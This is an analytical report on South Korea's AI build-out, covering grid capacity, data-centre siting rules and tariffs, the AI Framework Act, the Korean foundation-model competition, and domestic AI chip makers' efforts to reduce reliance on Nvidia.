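About half of South Koreans live in or around Seoul, and most of the country's data centres and many of its chip plants are there too. Much of the electricity is generated elsewhere, by nuclear reactors and coal plants on the coasts and solar farms in the south-west. The Asia Business Daily's *"No Future Without Power Grids"... KEPCO Accelerates Energy Highway Construction* describes how KEPCO is trying to connect power plants in the south and in Gangwon, the north-eastern province, to the area around the capital.

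A transmission line can carry only so much power before it overheats or the system becomes unstable. Operators also have to keep some capacity free so the remaining lines can take over if one fails. As a result, a power plant on the east coast may have to run below capacity while KEPCO turns away a large new customer near Seoul. Building more power plants on the coast does not help until there are more lines.

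New power lines take many years to build, largely because people living along the route object to pylons and substations. To speed up agreement, the government offers landowners up to 75% more compensation if they settle within three months, and officials hope to finish lines four years sooner, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Additional Compensation for Early Agreement by Landowners*. In August 2025 the government planned to extend the network by more than 30%, from 37,169 to 48,592 circuit kilometres, by 2030, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

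The largest project is a set of high-voltage direct-current cables along the west coast. They would carry up to 8 gigawatts from the south-west to the Seoul area in the 2030s and cost 7.9 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily. Direct current loses less power than alternating current over long distances, and the cables can run under the sea, which avoids putting pylons near homes.

But the government now wants chip factories in the south-west to use 6.3 gigawatts, much of it from the region's wind, solar and nuclear plants. Using power near its source is cheaper than sending it north. Even so, the south-west would need a lot more generation to supply both the new factories and an 8-gigawatt line. It would also need batteries or other power plants for nights when the wind is weak.

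Forecasts of electricity demand have risen faster than the grid can grow. Money Today (2026) reported in August that planners now expect AI data centres to need 11.9 gigawatts instead of 4. The next national electricity plan gives priority to 10.8 gigawatts from the first stage of data centres and leaves another 10 gigawatts to the plan after it. SK's expansion to 2035 therefore has no firm place yet in the country's power planning. For comparison, all Korean data centres had a capacity of 2.57 gigawatts in 2026, according to Samil PwC, and national demand peaked at about 97 gigawatts in August 2024.

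Energy specialists think the government has worked in the wrong order. One, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors*, recommended securing the power before choosing sites. Kim Yong-beom seems to share the worry, saying that a "monster called power" was chasing him and he feared it would catch up.

### Steering data centres to the provinces

Any large new user of electricity has to pass a grid impact assessment, in which officials check whether the local network can handle the load. The assessment gives up to 55 points for technical matters, such as spare capacity nearby, and up to 45 for others, such as the benefit to the local economy. Most projects need 70 points to pass, but data centres in the Seoul area have needed 75 since 16 November 2026 (이, 2026, *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*). Data centre companies called it unfair to single out one industry.

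The higher mark also applies to projects that were already awaiting a result, so it could affect Amazon Web Services. In 2025 the company promised Lee more than $5 billion of data centres, all in Incheon and Gyeonggi. The government welcomed the investment but has since made it harder to build there.

Most new data centre capacity was already planned for outside the Seoul area. During a trial of the assessment that began in August 2024, 64 projects with 7 gigawatts were outside the area and 28 projects with 1.9 gigawatts were inside it. But many developers may never build. 최 (2026) reports in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* that data centres made up 93% of the capacity in applications, and that there were fears companies were reserving good sites without intending to use them soon.

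A special law on AI data centres, which takes effect on 10 March 2027, makes the provinces more attractive. 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, sets out the main points of the draft decree:

- Data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul area need no grid assessment.
- Developers can apply to the science ministry for all their permits at once, and other agencies have ten days to give a first reply.
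- Developers have to name a construction date within one year of registering, to discourage them from reserving sites.

The government considered exempting data centres of up to 100 megawatts but settled on 50 because of the possible strain on local grids, according to 강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*. The lower limit would still cover both of OpenAI's delayed 20-megawatt data centres. The largest projects, which put the most strain on the grid, will still need an assessment, but the science and climate ministries are preparing help for them outside the decree. Megaprojects, and data centres that apply for all their permits at once, would move up the queue for assessment. The climate ministry also plans to amend its rules so that data centres in special zones designated under the new law need only the technical part of the assessment.

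The law also grants a permit automatically if an agency doesn't reject the application by a set deadline, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. The deadline for the grid assessment is 150 days. This makes delays less likely, but it doesn't add capacity to an overloaded line.

A parliamentary committee removed the provision that might have helped large data centres most, which would have let them buy electricity directly from gas-fired plants in the provinces. The concern was that tying such plants to single customers would make the national grid harder to run. Data centres can still contract directly with wind and solar producers, but they need power all night, so most will still rely on KEPCO. Gas has another drawback, since Korea imports 93% of its primary energy (Shin, 2026, *Korea's Electric Power Policy and Grid Modernization*).

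The law combined six bills from both main camps, the first dating from May 2025, before Lee took office. It therefore originated in Korean politics, and foreign AI companies would benefit from it in the same way as Korean ones.

### Electricity prices and the cost of the grid

Industrial customers have paid the same rates everywhere in Korea, even though supplying Seoul requires long lines and supplying a factory beside a power plant does not. In August 2026 the energy ministry and KEPCO proposed regional discounts, which Money Today's *Electricity rates for industrial use in Yeongnam and Honam regions to drop* (2026) lists per kilowatt-hour:

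| Region | Discount in won |
|---|---|
| South | 13–18 |
| Centre | 10–15 |
| Northern Seoul area | 6–10 |
| Southern Seoul area | 0–1 |

The average industrial price in 2025 was 181.9 won, so the largest discount is about 10%. The government wanted to start before the end of 2026.

Data centres may not get these discounts, because the draft covers only industrial users and the government has promised AI data centres a separate tariff. If the southern discount applied, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load would save 11 billion to 16 billion won a year on a bill of about 159 billion. The first 100 megawatts in Ulsan cost about 7 trillion won to build, so the yearly saving would be around 0.2% of the investment. A developer would gain much more from connecting to the grid a year earlier than from the discount.

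Chip plants would gain more. Those in the south-west could save up to 1 trillion won a year, according to Money Today's *South Korea's semiconductor industry in the Honam region expected to save* (2026). Plants drawing a constant 6.3 gigawatts would save almost exactly that much with the largest discount, so the figure probably includes plants that Samsung and SK hynix have not yet built.

Korean business leaders had asked for regional electricity prices well before the megaprojects. Chey of SK, speaking as head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, argued in July 2025 that the capital should pay more and areas near power plants less, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Taewon*. The draft lowers prices near power plants but raises them in no region, so KEPCO loses revenue everywhere.

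The ministry expects industry to save 2.8 trillion won a year. KEPCO is to recover part of this, with some help from the state, by paying power plants wholesale prices that vary by region. The 2027 budget proposal would give KEPCO 500 billion won in new capital, enough to cover about two months of the discounts. It also includes 88.1 billion won for underground lines and substations and 610.8 billion won for batteries and other equipment to keep the grid stable, according to Financial News (2026). These sums are small compared with the 7.9 trillion won for the west-coast cables alone.

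KEPCO therefore has to borrow for most of the new lines and recover the cost from its customers over decades. Households do not get the regional discounts but could pay for them indirectly, through higher bills or taxes. If the data centres open and run near full load, their payments will cover much of the cost of the lines. The public would lose most if KEPCO built a line for a data centre that never opened.

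### Ulsan and Donghae

Two data centres under construction show the extent of the state's help. The table also includes a smaller one in Gumi, which Samsung SDS began building in November 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*).

| | Ulsan | Donghae | Gumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | SK Telecom with Amazon Web Services | GS | Samsung SDS |
| First part | 100 MW, second half of 2027 | 100 MW, first half of 2028 | 60 MW, end of 2028 |
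| Planned total | 1 GW | 2.4 GW | 120 MW |
| Published cost | About 7 trillion won for the first part | Up to 120 trillion won for the whole site, with GPUs | 427 billion won announced |
| Known users | Amazon Web Services is a partner | None named | Samsung companies and outside customers |

#### Ulsan

Ulsan is an industrial city on the south-east coast, with oil refineries, a Hyundai car factory and nuclear reactors nearby. SK and Amazon announced the data centre in June 2025, before Lee's meetings with foreign company heads that autumn.

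In September 2026 Chey said the expansion had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that SK would probably announce it soon, according to Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*. He was referring to negotiations with global technology companies, so SK hopes to sell this capacity but has not yet built it. If the remaining 900 megawatts of the planned gigawatt cost as much per megawatt as the first part, they would require about 63 trillion won, several times SK Telecom's yearly revenue.

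Chey warned at the same event that the industry might invest huge sums for little return, even though he plans 15 gigawatts of data centres. His concern explains why SK is starting with 100 megawatts and a partner that already sells computing power worldwide.

#### Donghae

Local officials can evidently work quickly when a project has the president's attention. Lee attended the groundbreaking in Donghae, an east coast port in Gangwon, on 28 November 2026, five months after the megaproject announcement. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026), which draws on Korean newspapers, reports that the province signed an agreement with GS and the city in July and completed the grid assessment within three months. The city issued a permit for the first building in October.

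GS has permits only for the first 100 megawatts. It plans 1.2 gigawatts by 2029 and another 1.2 by 2030, so the site would have to grow twelvefold within about a year of opening. Neither GS nor the government has explained which power plants or new power lines would supply it. GS's coal-fired plant in Donghae, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, would be an obvious source, but its electricity would have to go through KEPCO because the new law allows direct contracts only with renewable producers.

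The funding is equally uncertain. Buildings, power and cooling for the whole site would cost about 30 trillion won, and GPUs and memory would raise the total to as much as 120 trillion. GS might leave its tenants to buy that equipment, which makes up as much as three quarters of the total. As of late November, GS had named no tenant, GPU supplier or financial partner. It can still build the first part and wait for customers before building the rest of the planned 2.4 gigawatts.

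Donghae suits the government's policy better than almost anywhere else because it has power plants whose output is hard to send to Seoul. A data centre beside them would use that electricity without a new transmission line across the mountains. GS also mentioned seawater cooling as a possibility.

#### Jobs, water and local consent

AI data centres will probably bring few jobs to the provinces. The science ministry's draft decree would require 20% less parking at them than at other buildings of the same size, because fewer people work there, and local governments could reduce the requirement further. Construction will employ many more people for a few years. A chip plant would create many more jobs in a region than a data centre that uses the same amount of power.

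Bizhankook reports that critics also worry the government is giving global technology companies too much water and electricity while the United States is increasingly slowing data centre construction. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the aim was to give companies the infrastructure to invest at home instead of abroad. This is a good reason to supply SK's or Samsung's own factories, but a weaker one for supplying a data centre in which a foreign tenant would earn most of the profit.

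The ministry plans to issue its guidelines on consulting people near data centres only in the first half of 2027, after GS has started work in Donghae. Local governments that want a special zone will have to submit a plan for winning residents' acceptance, and the state can help pay for local facilities or for reusing waste heat. These benefits could reduce opposition, but they are easier to negotiate before construction starts.

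### Rules on industrial groups' money

Foreign AI companies also care about Korea's rules, several of which changed while Lee was courting their leaders. The change most clearly linked to a visit concerns how Korean groups may raise money.

Korean law keeps industrial and financial businesses apart so that a chaebol can't use bank customers' savings to finance its own factories. Related rules limit how a holding company can structure its group. SK hynix is two levels below SK's holding company, and a company in that position has had to own 100% of any Korean subsidiary, so SK hynix could not set up a company for a new factory and let an outside investor buy a stake in it.

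Kim Yong-beom raised the possibility of easing these rules on 1 October 2025, the day Lee met Altman, because supplying Stargate would require so much investment. In December 2025 the finance ministry proposed lowering the 100% minimum to 50% for advanced industries such as chips, with approval from the competition regulator. The proposal needed a change in the law.

OpenAI's expected orders gave the government a reason to act, but the proposal would mainly benefit SK hynix. OpenAI would benefit only indirectly, through a larger supply of memory, so the proposal is hard to call a concession to OpenAI. By the autumn of 2026, higher memory prices had multiplied SK hynix's revenue, and it had less need for outside investors. The rule may matter more in a slump, when the company would have less of its own money to finish its factories.

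### The AI Framework Act

The AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and places duties on companies that offer generative AI, very large models, or AI for sensitive uses such as medicine or hiring. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label some of its output. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risks of those models. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

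For American companies, the main change is that they need to check these duties before launching a product, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The highest fine is only 30 million won, or about $21,000. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends on 22 January 2027. Until then, a company that breaks the rules would normally get advice or an order to correct the problem.

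IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government's draft decree made the law's controls largely symbolic by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It also points out that officials renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, shifting the emphasis from oversight to growth. A $21,000 fine would not deter OpenAI or Google, but an order from the ministry might, because both want to sell to Korean companies and public bodies that have to obey the law themselves.

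Parliament passed the act in December 2024, under Yoon, with the 30 million won limit already in it, so the light penalties were not a favour to the companies Lee courted. The grace period came a year later, after Korean start-ups and industry groups had complained that they were not ready. It benefits Naver, LG and Upstage as well as American AI companies.

### Maps and digital trade

Google had long wanted to export detailed map data, at a scale of 1:5,000, so that Google Maps could give proper walking and driving directions in Korea. The government refused in 2007 and 2016, mainly because the maps could help North Korea locate military sites when combined with satellite pictures. The refusals also benefited Naver and Kakao, which have good maps of their own.

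Google applied again in February 2025, and the government conditionally approved the request on 27 February 2026. Google has to hide sensitive sites in its images and have a Korean partner process the data on servers in Korea. Officials then check what leaves the country. These conditions address part of the security concern and let the government stop an export, but it can't easily recall data once it is abroad.

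The evidence suggests that the approval, in effect a concession to Google, came out of trade talks with the United States. American trade officials had listed the map restrictions as a barrier for years, and in November 2025 Korea promised Washington that it would make it easier to transfer location data across borders. The approval came two months before Hassabis signed his agreement in Seoul, but it was probably not a result of Korea's dealings with DeepMind.

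That promise appeared in a joint fact sheet that the two governments published on 14 November 2025, which also covered lower American tariffs and $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States. Korea also promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules for online platforms or in the fees that large content providers pay to Korean networks. The fact sheet is not a treaty, and an American company can't sue over it, but the United States can raise tariffs, which gives Korea a strong reason to keep its promises.

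These promises limit what the government can offer Korean companies. Theresia reports that the government wants the new data centres to give priority to Korean AI chips and software. A preference for Korean software or cloud services could look like the discrimination the government has promised to avoid, especially if a data centre has received public money, scarce power or a special tariff. The government could reduce that risk by paying for research on Korean chips and letting the data centres choose what to buy, but the chips would then have to compete with Nvidia's on performance.

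The megaprojects may cause a second trade dispute. Lee's government hopes to sell Korean data centre technology abroad. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) notes that Washington was scrutinising government support for exports when GS broke ground in Donghae. American AI companies might well welcome cheap land and power in Gangwon, but American makers of cooling or power equipment might complain that the same support subsidises their Korean competitors.

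## Dependence on foreign suppliers and the Korean alternatives

Lee's government wants Korean chips and software in the new data centres. So far it has bought its GPUs from Nvidia, and the most capable models that Korean companies and ministries can use belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Buying abroad makes a country dependent only if switching suppliers would cost so much that it has to accept higher prices or worse terms. South Korea is trying to lower that cost by funding Korean models and chips, and by working with AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs.

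### Code written for Nvidia's processors

Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for calculations other than graphics. CUDA includes an extension of the programming language C++ and libraries of ready-made code for common tasks, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing results between GPUs. Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own processors.

Most AI researchers do not write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls Nvidia's libraries but can call other companies' instead, so they may be able to move a small experiment to an AMD GPU with few changes.

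Large systems are harder to move to another chip. To make a model run fast, engineers write kernels, short programs that run on the GPU and process data in blocks sized to just fit its fastest memory. Another chip has a different amount of that memory, so the same blocks may run slowly or not fit. The engineers have to redesign the kernels and check that the model still gives the same answers. They also have to replace the code that keeps thousands of processors in step, and a mistake there may show up only after days of training.

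Expensive processors may stand idle in the meantime. The science ministry values the GPUs it lends to each team in its foundation model competition at about 40 billion won for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). A team that lost four weeks adapting its code to processors of the same value would waste about 6 billion won of computing time, on top of the engineers' pay. A cheaper chip would save money only if its lower price more than covered these costs.

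Kim Han-joon, the chief technology officer of the Korean chip maker FuriosaAI, told an industry meeting in August 2026 that a customer tied to one vendor loses its choice on both price and supply. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic use processors from several vendors (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축*). Kim's company sells an alternative to Nvidia, but his point is sound. Using several vendors is easier for OpenAI than for a Korean university, however, because OpenAI can pay engineers to write the same software for each vendor's processors.

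The 260,000 GPUs will strengthen the habit of using CUDA, since students and start-ups who learn on them will learn CUDA. AI coding tools should make it easier for Nvidia's customers to leave because they can already translate much of the CUDA code, although people still have to test the result on the new chips.

### Models on other companies' computers

A Korean bank that builds a service on ChatGPT or Claude usually sends each request to computers run by the American developer or its cloud partners. The developer can raise the price, limit each customer's usage, or retire the model version the bank has tested. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. After complaints, it restored the model for paying users within days.

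Changing models is easier than changing processors, because all the leading models accept requests in ordinary language. A customer still has to rewrite its instructions, connect the new model to its databases and repeat its tests, but this may take weeks instead of months. Samsung already lets some staff use three companies' models, and Samsung SDS sells two of them. Being able to switch protects Korean customers reasonably well if any one company raises its prices.

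Government security work depends more on a single supplier's goodwill. Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, said in September 2026 that OpenAI was working to give the Korean government fast access to its most advanced models, 안 reports in the Stargate Korea interview. OpenAI runs this programme separately from its private-sector business and works with several state bodies, including KISA, the agency that responds to cyberattacks. Samsung SDS is the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Samsung companies are to use the cyber model first, and OpenAI expects to offer it to others if the pilot goes well.

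A model that finds weaknesses in software helps defenders most if they get it before attackers have anything similar. Early access is therefore very useful in the first weeks after a new model appears, which is also when OpenAI could most easily withhold it. Harrison Kim described an effort but guaranteed nothing and gave no terms. KISA would need to know how long its access lasts and what OpenAI can see, because asking a foreign company's model about an unrepaired weakness may reveal the weakness to that company.

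### Foreign laboratories and Korean researchers

AMD plans to open a research centre in South Korea by the end of 2026 and hire hundreds of researchers, according to *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds* (Hyun, 2026). That is far more than the ten engineers Lee requested from Google. The centre could add to Korea's skills or take them from Korean employers, depending largely on whom it hires.

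New graduates who cannot find work would clearly benefit from a few years in a large company's laboratory, which would give them the experience that Korean employers seem to want. AMD has also promised to help train graduate students.

AMD's centre, which is to develop software for AI chips, would however compete with FuriosaAI and its Korean rivals for experienced engineers. Few people can do this work, and a start-up would struggle to match AMD's pay. The engineers would still work and pay income tax in Korea, but AMD would own most of what they produced.

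People also move from foreign companies to Korean ones. Charlie Foo, who held senior posts at Nvidia, advises FuriosaAI, and his Singapore investment firm has put money into the company. South Korea would benefit, even if AMD would not, if an AMD centre trained engineers for five years and some of them then left for Korean start-ups. The government could find out whether this happens by asking the foreign laboratories how many people they hire from Korean companies and where their staff go next.

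### Washington's rules

Having several American suppliers makes Korea less dependent on any one of them, but gives it much less protection from the United States government, whose export rules apply to all of them. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of AI processors to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models. The rule placed South Korea among 18 partners that faced few restrictions. Donald Trump's administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

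The United States can also limit what South Korea sells. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including exports by Samsung and SK hynix, which use American technology to make it.

The order that made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models in June 2026 showed how quickly access to a model can end. A bank or ministry that uses a model over the internet could lose it the day such an order is issued. If Washington stopped sales of GPUs, by contrast, those already in Korean data centres would keep running for years, though repairs and software updates would become harder.

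The risk of losing access to foreign models is the strongest argument for a Korean one. To serve as insurance, a Korean model has to be good enough to take over important work, though not the best in the world, and Korean organisations have to know how to use it before they need it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer some of the same protection, but many of the best come from China, and Korean security agencies may not want to rely on those.

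### The competition for a Korean model

In June 2025 the government launched a competition to develop a foundation model in Korea. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry chose five teams and in January 2026 eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. Naver had used part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry judged its entry not independent enough. The ministry then changed its rules to admit another team, led by the start-up Motif Technologies.

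Motif joined after January and was eliminated by August. The table shows the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The figures come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

| Team | Model | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
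| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Went through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Went through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Went through |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), an impressive result for a start-up with a small research staff. Upstage's score was 79% of Motif's and LG's was 66%, so by this measure the other three teams were all well short of 95% of the world's best. The vice-minister of science, Ryu Jemyung, said the gap had narrowed since the first round.

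The ministry lent the teams about 768 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, almost certainly per team. At 40 billion won for six months, 1,000 GPUs cost about 9,000 won ($6.50) each per hour, which is a plausible rent. If the three teams shared 1,000, renting a GPU for six months would cost as much as buying one. On the per-team reading, the three finalists would be using about 3,000 GPUs, or roughly 30% of the public GPUs in service.

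#### Why the highest scorer lost

Motif objected to the result and asked the ministry to publish detailed scores, but said it was not trying to rejoin the competition. The ministry had based 40 points on benchmarks, 35 on experts' opinions and 25 on users' opinions. Of the 40 benchmark points, the international index counted for 25 and a test by a Korean state agency for 15.

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points, which would happen if the ministry divided a score out of 100 by four. On the same assumption, the teams averaged about 9 of the 25 points for the index and 13 of the 15 for the Korean test, so the Korean test was too easy to separate them. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the experts' marks and 5 points apart in the users' marks, and these gaps could together more than cancel Motif's lead.

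Ryu said Motif had done less well on how easy its model was to use and apply. The ministry added that it had agreed on the criteria with the companies and published them. It had also asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorising, whether any team had tuned its model to the test questions. Motif wanted to know whether users had known which company made each model, a fair question from a small start-up competing with LG and SK.

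The scoring made some sense for choosing a model for offices and factories. LG had done well on reliability, SK Telecom already ran its model in large commercial services, and Upstage had connected its model to the internet portal Daum. But the scoring was a poor way to find the team most likely to catch up with OpenAI. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, seemed to accept part of this criticism. He questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier could still be valid when AI changed every three to six months.

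#### A second project

In October 2026 the ministry announced a separate project to build a frontier model, which would start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won of state money. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The state would take shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could share any profits, and private investors would have to match its money. The state may set up a special company for this.

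The project depends on parliament's vote on the 2027 budget in December. IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the ministry could choose a lead developer by February, when it also plans to name the two winners of the older competition. The winners will not get the new money automatically. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that other companies can compete for it, which could give Motif or Naver another chance. Each winner can still have 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027 and either apply its model to particular industries or join the frontier project.

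About 3.9 trillion won, or 83% of the money, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. These are almost certainly the 10,000 already in the government's 2027 budget proposal at about that price. If so, the frontier project would take all the GPUs the state planned to buy that year, and start-ups and universities would have to rely on GPUs bought earlier.

With 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, the winning team could have about 35 times the computing power each team has now. This estimate uses Nvidia's figure for training performance, which is about 3.5 times that of the previous generation per GPU, rather than the sixfold gain reported in Korea. The project would still be small by international standards. At the density Nvidia expects in Naver's Sejong data centre, the gigawatt that Anthropic and SK Telecom have discussed would hold about 500,000 of these GPUs, fifty times as many as the national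 project.

#### Critics and defenders

Bae defends having two projects by saying they serve different needs. He says companies need models that suit their field, cost and security requirements, and that not all of these models have to be huge. The frontier model is for unsolved scientific problems and for cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos made the ministry reconsider its plans.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the division will last. He expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and wonders whether the older project would then continue only for the sake of policy. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, wants the government to state what the new model should achieve and by when, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also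 advises against paying twice for the same datasets, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

Bae's distinction is reasonable for work where cost matters. A hospital that sorts thousands of forms a day doesn't need to pay for a frontier model if a small one makes as few mistakes. Lee Seong-yeob is probably right about ministries and large companies that choose mainly on quality, but many of them could choose a foreign model as easily as a Korean one.

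Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, attacked the government's explanation that AI had progressed faster than expected. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the competition began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". His criticism is fair when applied to the 95% target, which was bound to rise as the leading companies improved. The government could have expected that improvement, though probably not how much more computing power its competitors would soon have.

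OpenAI has not publicly objected to Korean models. Harrison Kim said customers needed a choice of models at different prices, including domestic ones, and that state investment would help OpenAI in the long run because it trained people and strengthened the industry. Being generous carries little risk while the Korean models are well behind. OpenAI may also hope to hire some of the people trained, or sell to the companies they join.

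### Korean AI chips

Korean start-ups are concentrating on inference, the running of a model after training. Inference is easier to move from Nvidia chips than training is, because the customer has to adapt a finished model instead of a whole training system. The start-ups' neural processing units (NPUs) do fewer kinds of calculation than a GPU, so they can leave out circuits that AI models do not use, which saves electricity. But a new type of model may need a calculation that NPUs do badly.

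The table shows the products of four companies and their sales in 2025, from an iNews24 article of September 2026.

| Company | Main products | Customers and trials | Sales in 2025 (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | Atom and Rebel100, for data centres and robots | British research cluster, water-cleaning robots in the United Arab Emirates | 32.0 billion |
| FuriosaAI | RNGD, for data centres | Samsung SDS's cloud, data centres in Portugal and Sweden | 5.7 billion |
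| DeepX | DX-M1, for devices | 77 orders worth more than $13 million, mostly small | 3.3 billion |
| HyperAccel | Verda, for language models | Joint development with LG Electronics | 2.2 billion |

Together they sold about 43 billion won of products, enough to buy about 200 Nvidia GPUs at the government's 2026 price. Some of the customers are also still at an early stage. Cuckoo, for example, has shown only samples of a water purifier that uses a DeepX chip and makes coffee on voice command.

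FuriosaAI has grown quickly since then. It began making a first batch of 4,000 RNGD processors in January 2026 and expected to make 20,000 during the year and more than 40,000 in 2027. In November it completed a $620 million investment round that valued it at about $2.9 billion, according to Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*, which carries the company's press release. The valuation is more than 600 times the company's 2025 sales, so it reflects investors' hopes for future growth. South Korea's National Growth Fund provided $280 million (45%) of the investment, and foreign investors provided $110 million.

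FuriosaAI's customers matter more for Korea's independence than its valuation. LG runs its EXAONE models on FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, and Upstage uses the chip too. Both companies can therefore train a model on Nvidia GPUs lent by the state and then serve it on Korean processors. If that works at scale, Korea would still need Nvidia to develop new models, but an interruption in GPU sales would do less harm to everyday services. Even then, Korea would not control the whole supply chain, because TSMC makes RNGD in Taiwan.

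#### The first large customer

Companies rarely buy a new processor for a whole data centre until someone else has shown it is reliable. Park Sung-hyun, the head of Rebellions, asked parliament in September 2026 for a chance to prove his chips in South Korea. He said the National AI Computing Center and other public buyers should compare processors by actual performance instead of writing requirements around a particular foreign GPU, according to *엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소* (권, 2026). FuriosaAI's head, June Paik, wanted the government to go further and create a market by installing Korean chips on a large scale.

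Park's proposal is the better one to try first. A performance test would be open to Nvidia and AMD too, so it would fit Korea's promise not to discriminate against American companies. It would also protect the public from paying for chips that do not work well. Paik's proposal could give Korean companies the volume they need to cut costs, but the state would carry the risk if customers did not want the machines.

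Rebellions has found some of this support abroad. It and Callosum, a British AI computing company, are supplying more than 100 racks of NPUs to a research cluster that the British government supports. Britain is letting researchers try an alternative to Nvidia at public expense, even though the chips are foreign. The centre in Haenam could give Korean chips a similar test, but it is not due to open until the end of 2028.

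Other speakers told parliament that good chips would not be enough. Cho Jae-hong of DeepX said large foreign customers wanted quality guarantees of three to ten years, and that early trials with them cost hundreds of millions of won. Kim Joo-young of HyperAccel said building a prototype was different from reliably delivering 10,000 chips a month. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association said success in memory was a poor guide because memory chips follow common standards, so a well-made one sells, whereas an AI processor also needs software, models and a data centre built around it. CUDA gives Nvidia an advantage here that subsidising chip production alone will not overcome.

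### AMD's research centre

AMD has the same problem on a larger scale. Its GPUs compete with Nvidia's, but far fewer programmers know ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source alternative to CUDA. South Korean start-ups could help AMD attract developers, and AMD could give the start-ups access to customers they cannot reach alone.

Bae and AMD's head, Lisa Su, signed a memorandum in San Francisco in July 2026. *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center* (Nam, 2026) describes the memorandum's two main parts as a research centre and a system that combines AMD's processors with Korean NPUs. Such a system might use a GPU to read a long document and an NPU to write the answer, since the two tasks put different demands on a chip. Moon Kyung-sun of AMD Korea said the company had never agreed to build such a system with another country's NPUs.

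The plan has become more specific since July. Su met Ryu and 13 Korean companies in Seoul in October, and the ministry and AMD held a steering committee, which is to meet regularly, on 4 November (박, 2026, *과기정통부, AMD와 AI 반도체 협력 본격화…운영위 정기 개최*). The same day, AMD announced a first cluster in Seoul for spring 2027. AMD will supply ordinary processors and GPUs, FuriosaAI the NPUs, and MangoBoost the chips that move data between them (권, 2026, *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축*). AMD is also considering bringing Helios, its newest system of linked GPUs, to Korea in 2027.

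Keith Strier, a senior vice-president at AMD, said the company had promised to build Korean technology into its own products as well as bring its products to Korea. Building in Korean technology is a more useful promise than another sale of GPUs. If FuriosaAI's chips worked with ROCm, AMD's software, programmers who already knew ROCm could use the chips without learning new software, in Korea or anywhere else.

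The cluster is only a test, however. AMD has not published the cluster's size or promised to buy any Korean chips, and it could later make a similar inference chip itself. If it did, Korean companies would depend on a competitor's software, but because most of ROCm is open source, they could keep using and changing the version they had, which they could not do with CUDA.

Rebellions is also keeping its options open. Park met Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in August, about two weeks before asking parliament to stop tailoring public tenders to foreign GPUs.

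### Dealing with rivals one at a time

The agreement with AMD shows the main benefit of approaching each company separately. Bae said in August that a country could not build AI data centres just by filling them with particular foreign GPUs, such as Nvidia's, and his ministry had already found a second supplier willing to offer something different. A single agreement with a group of companies would have taken longer, and competitors negotiating terms together might have faced antitrust problems.

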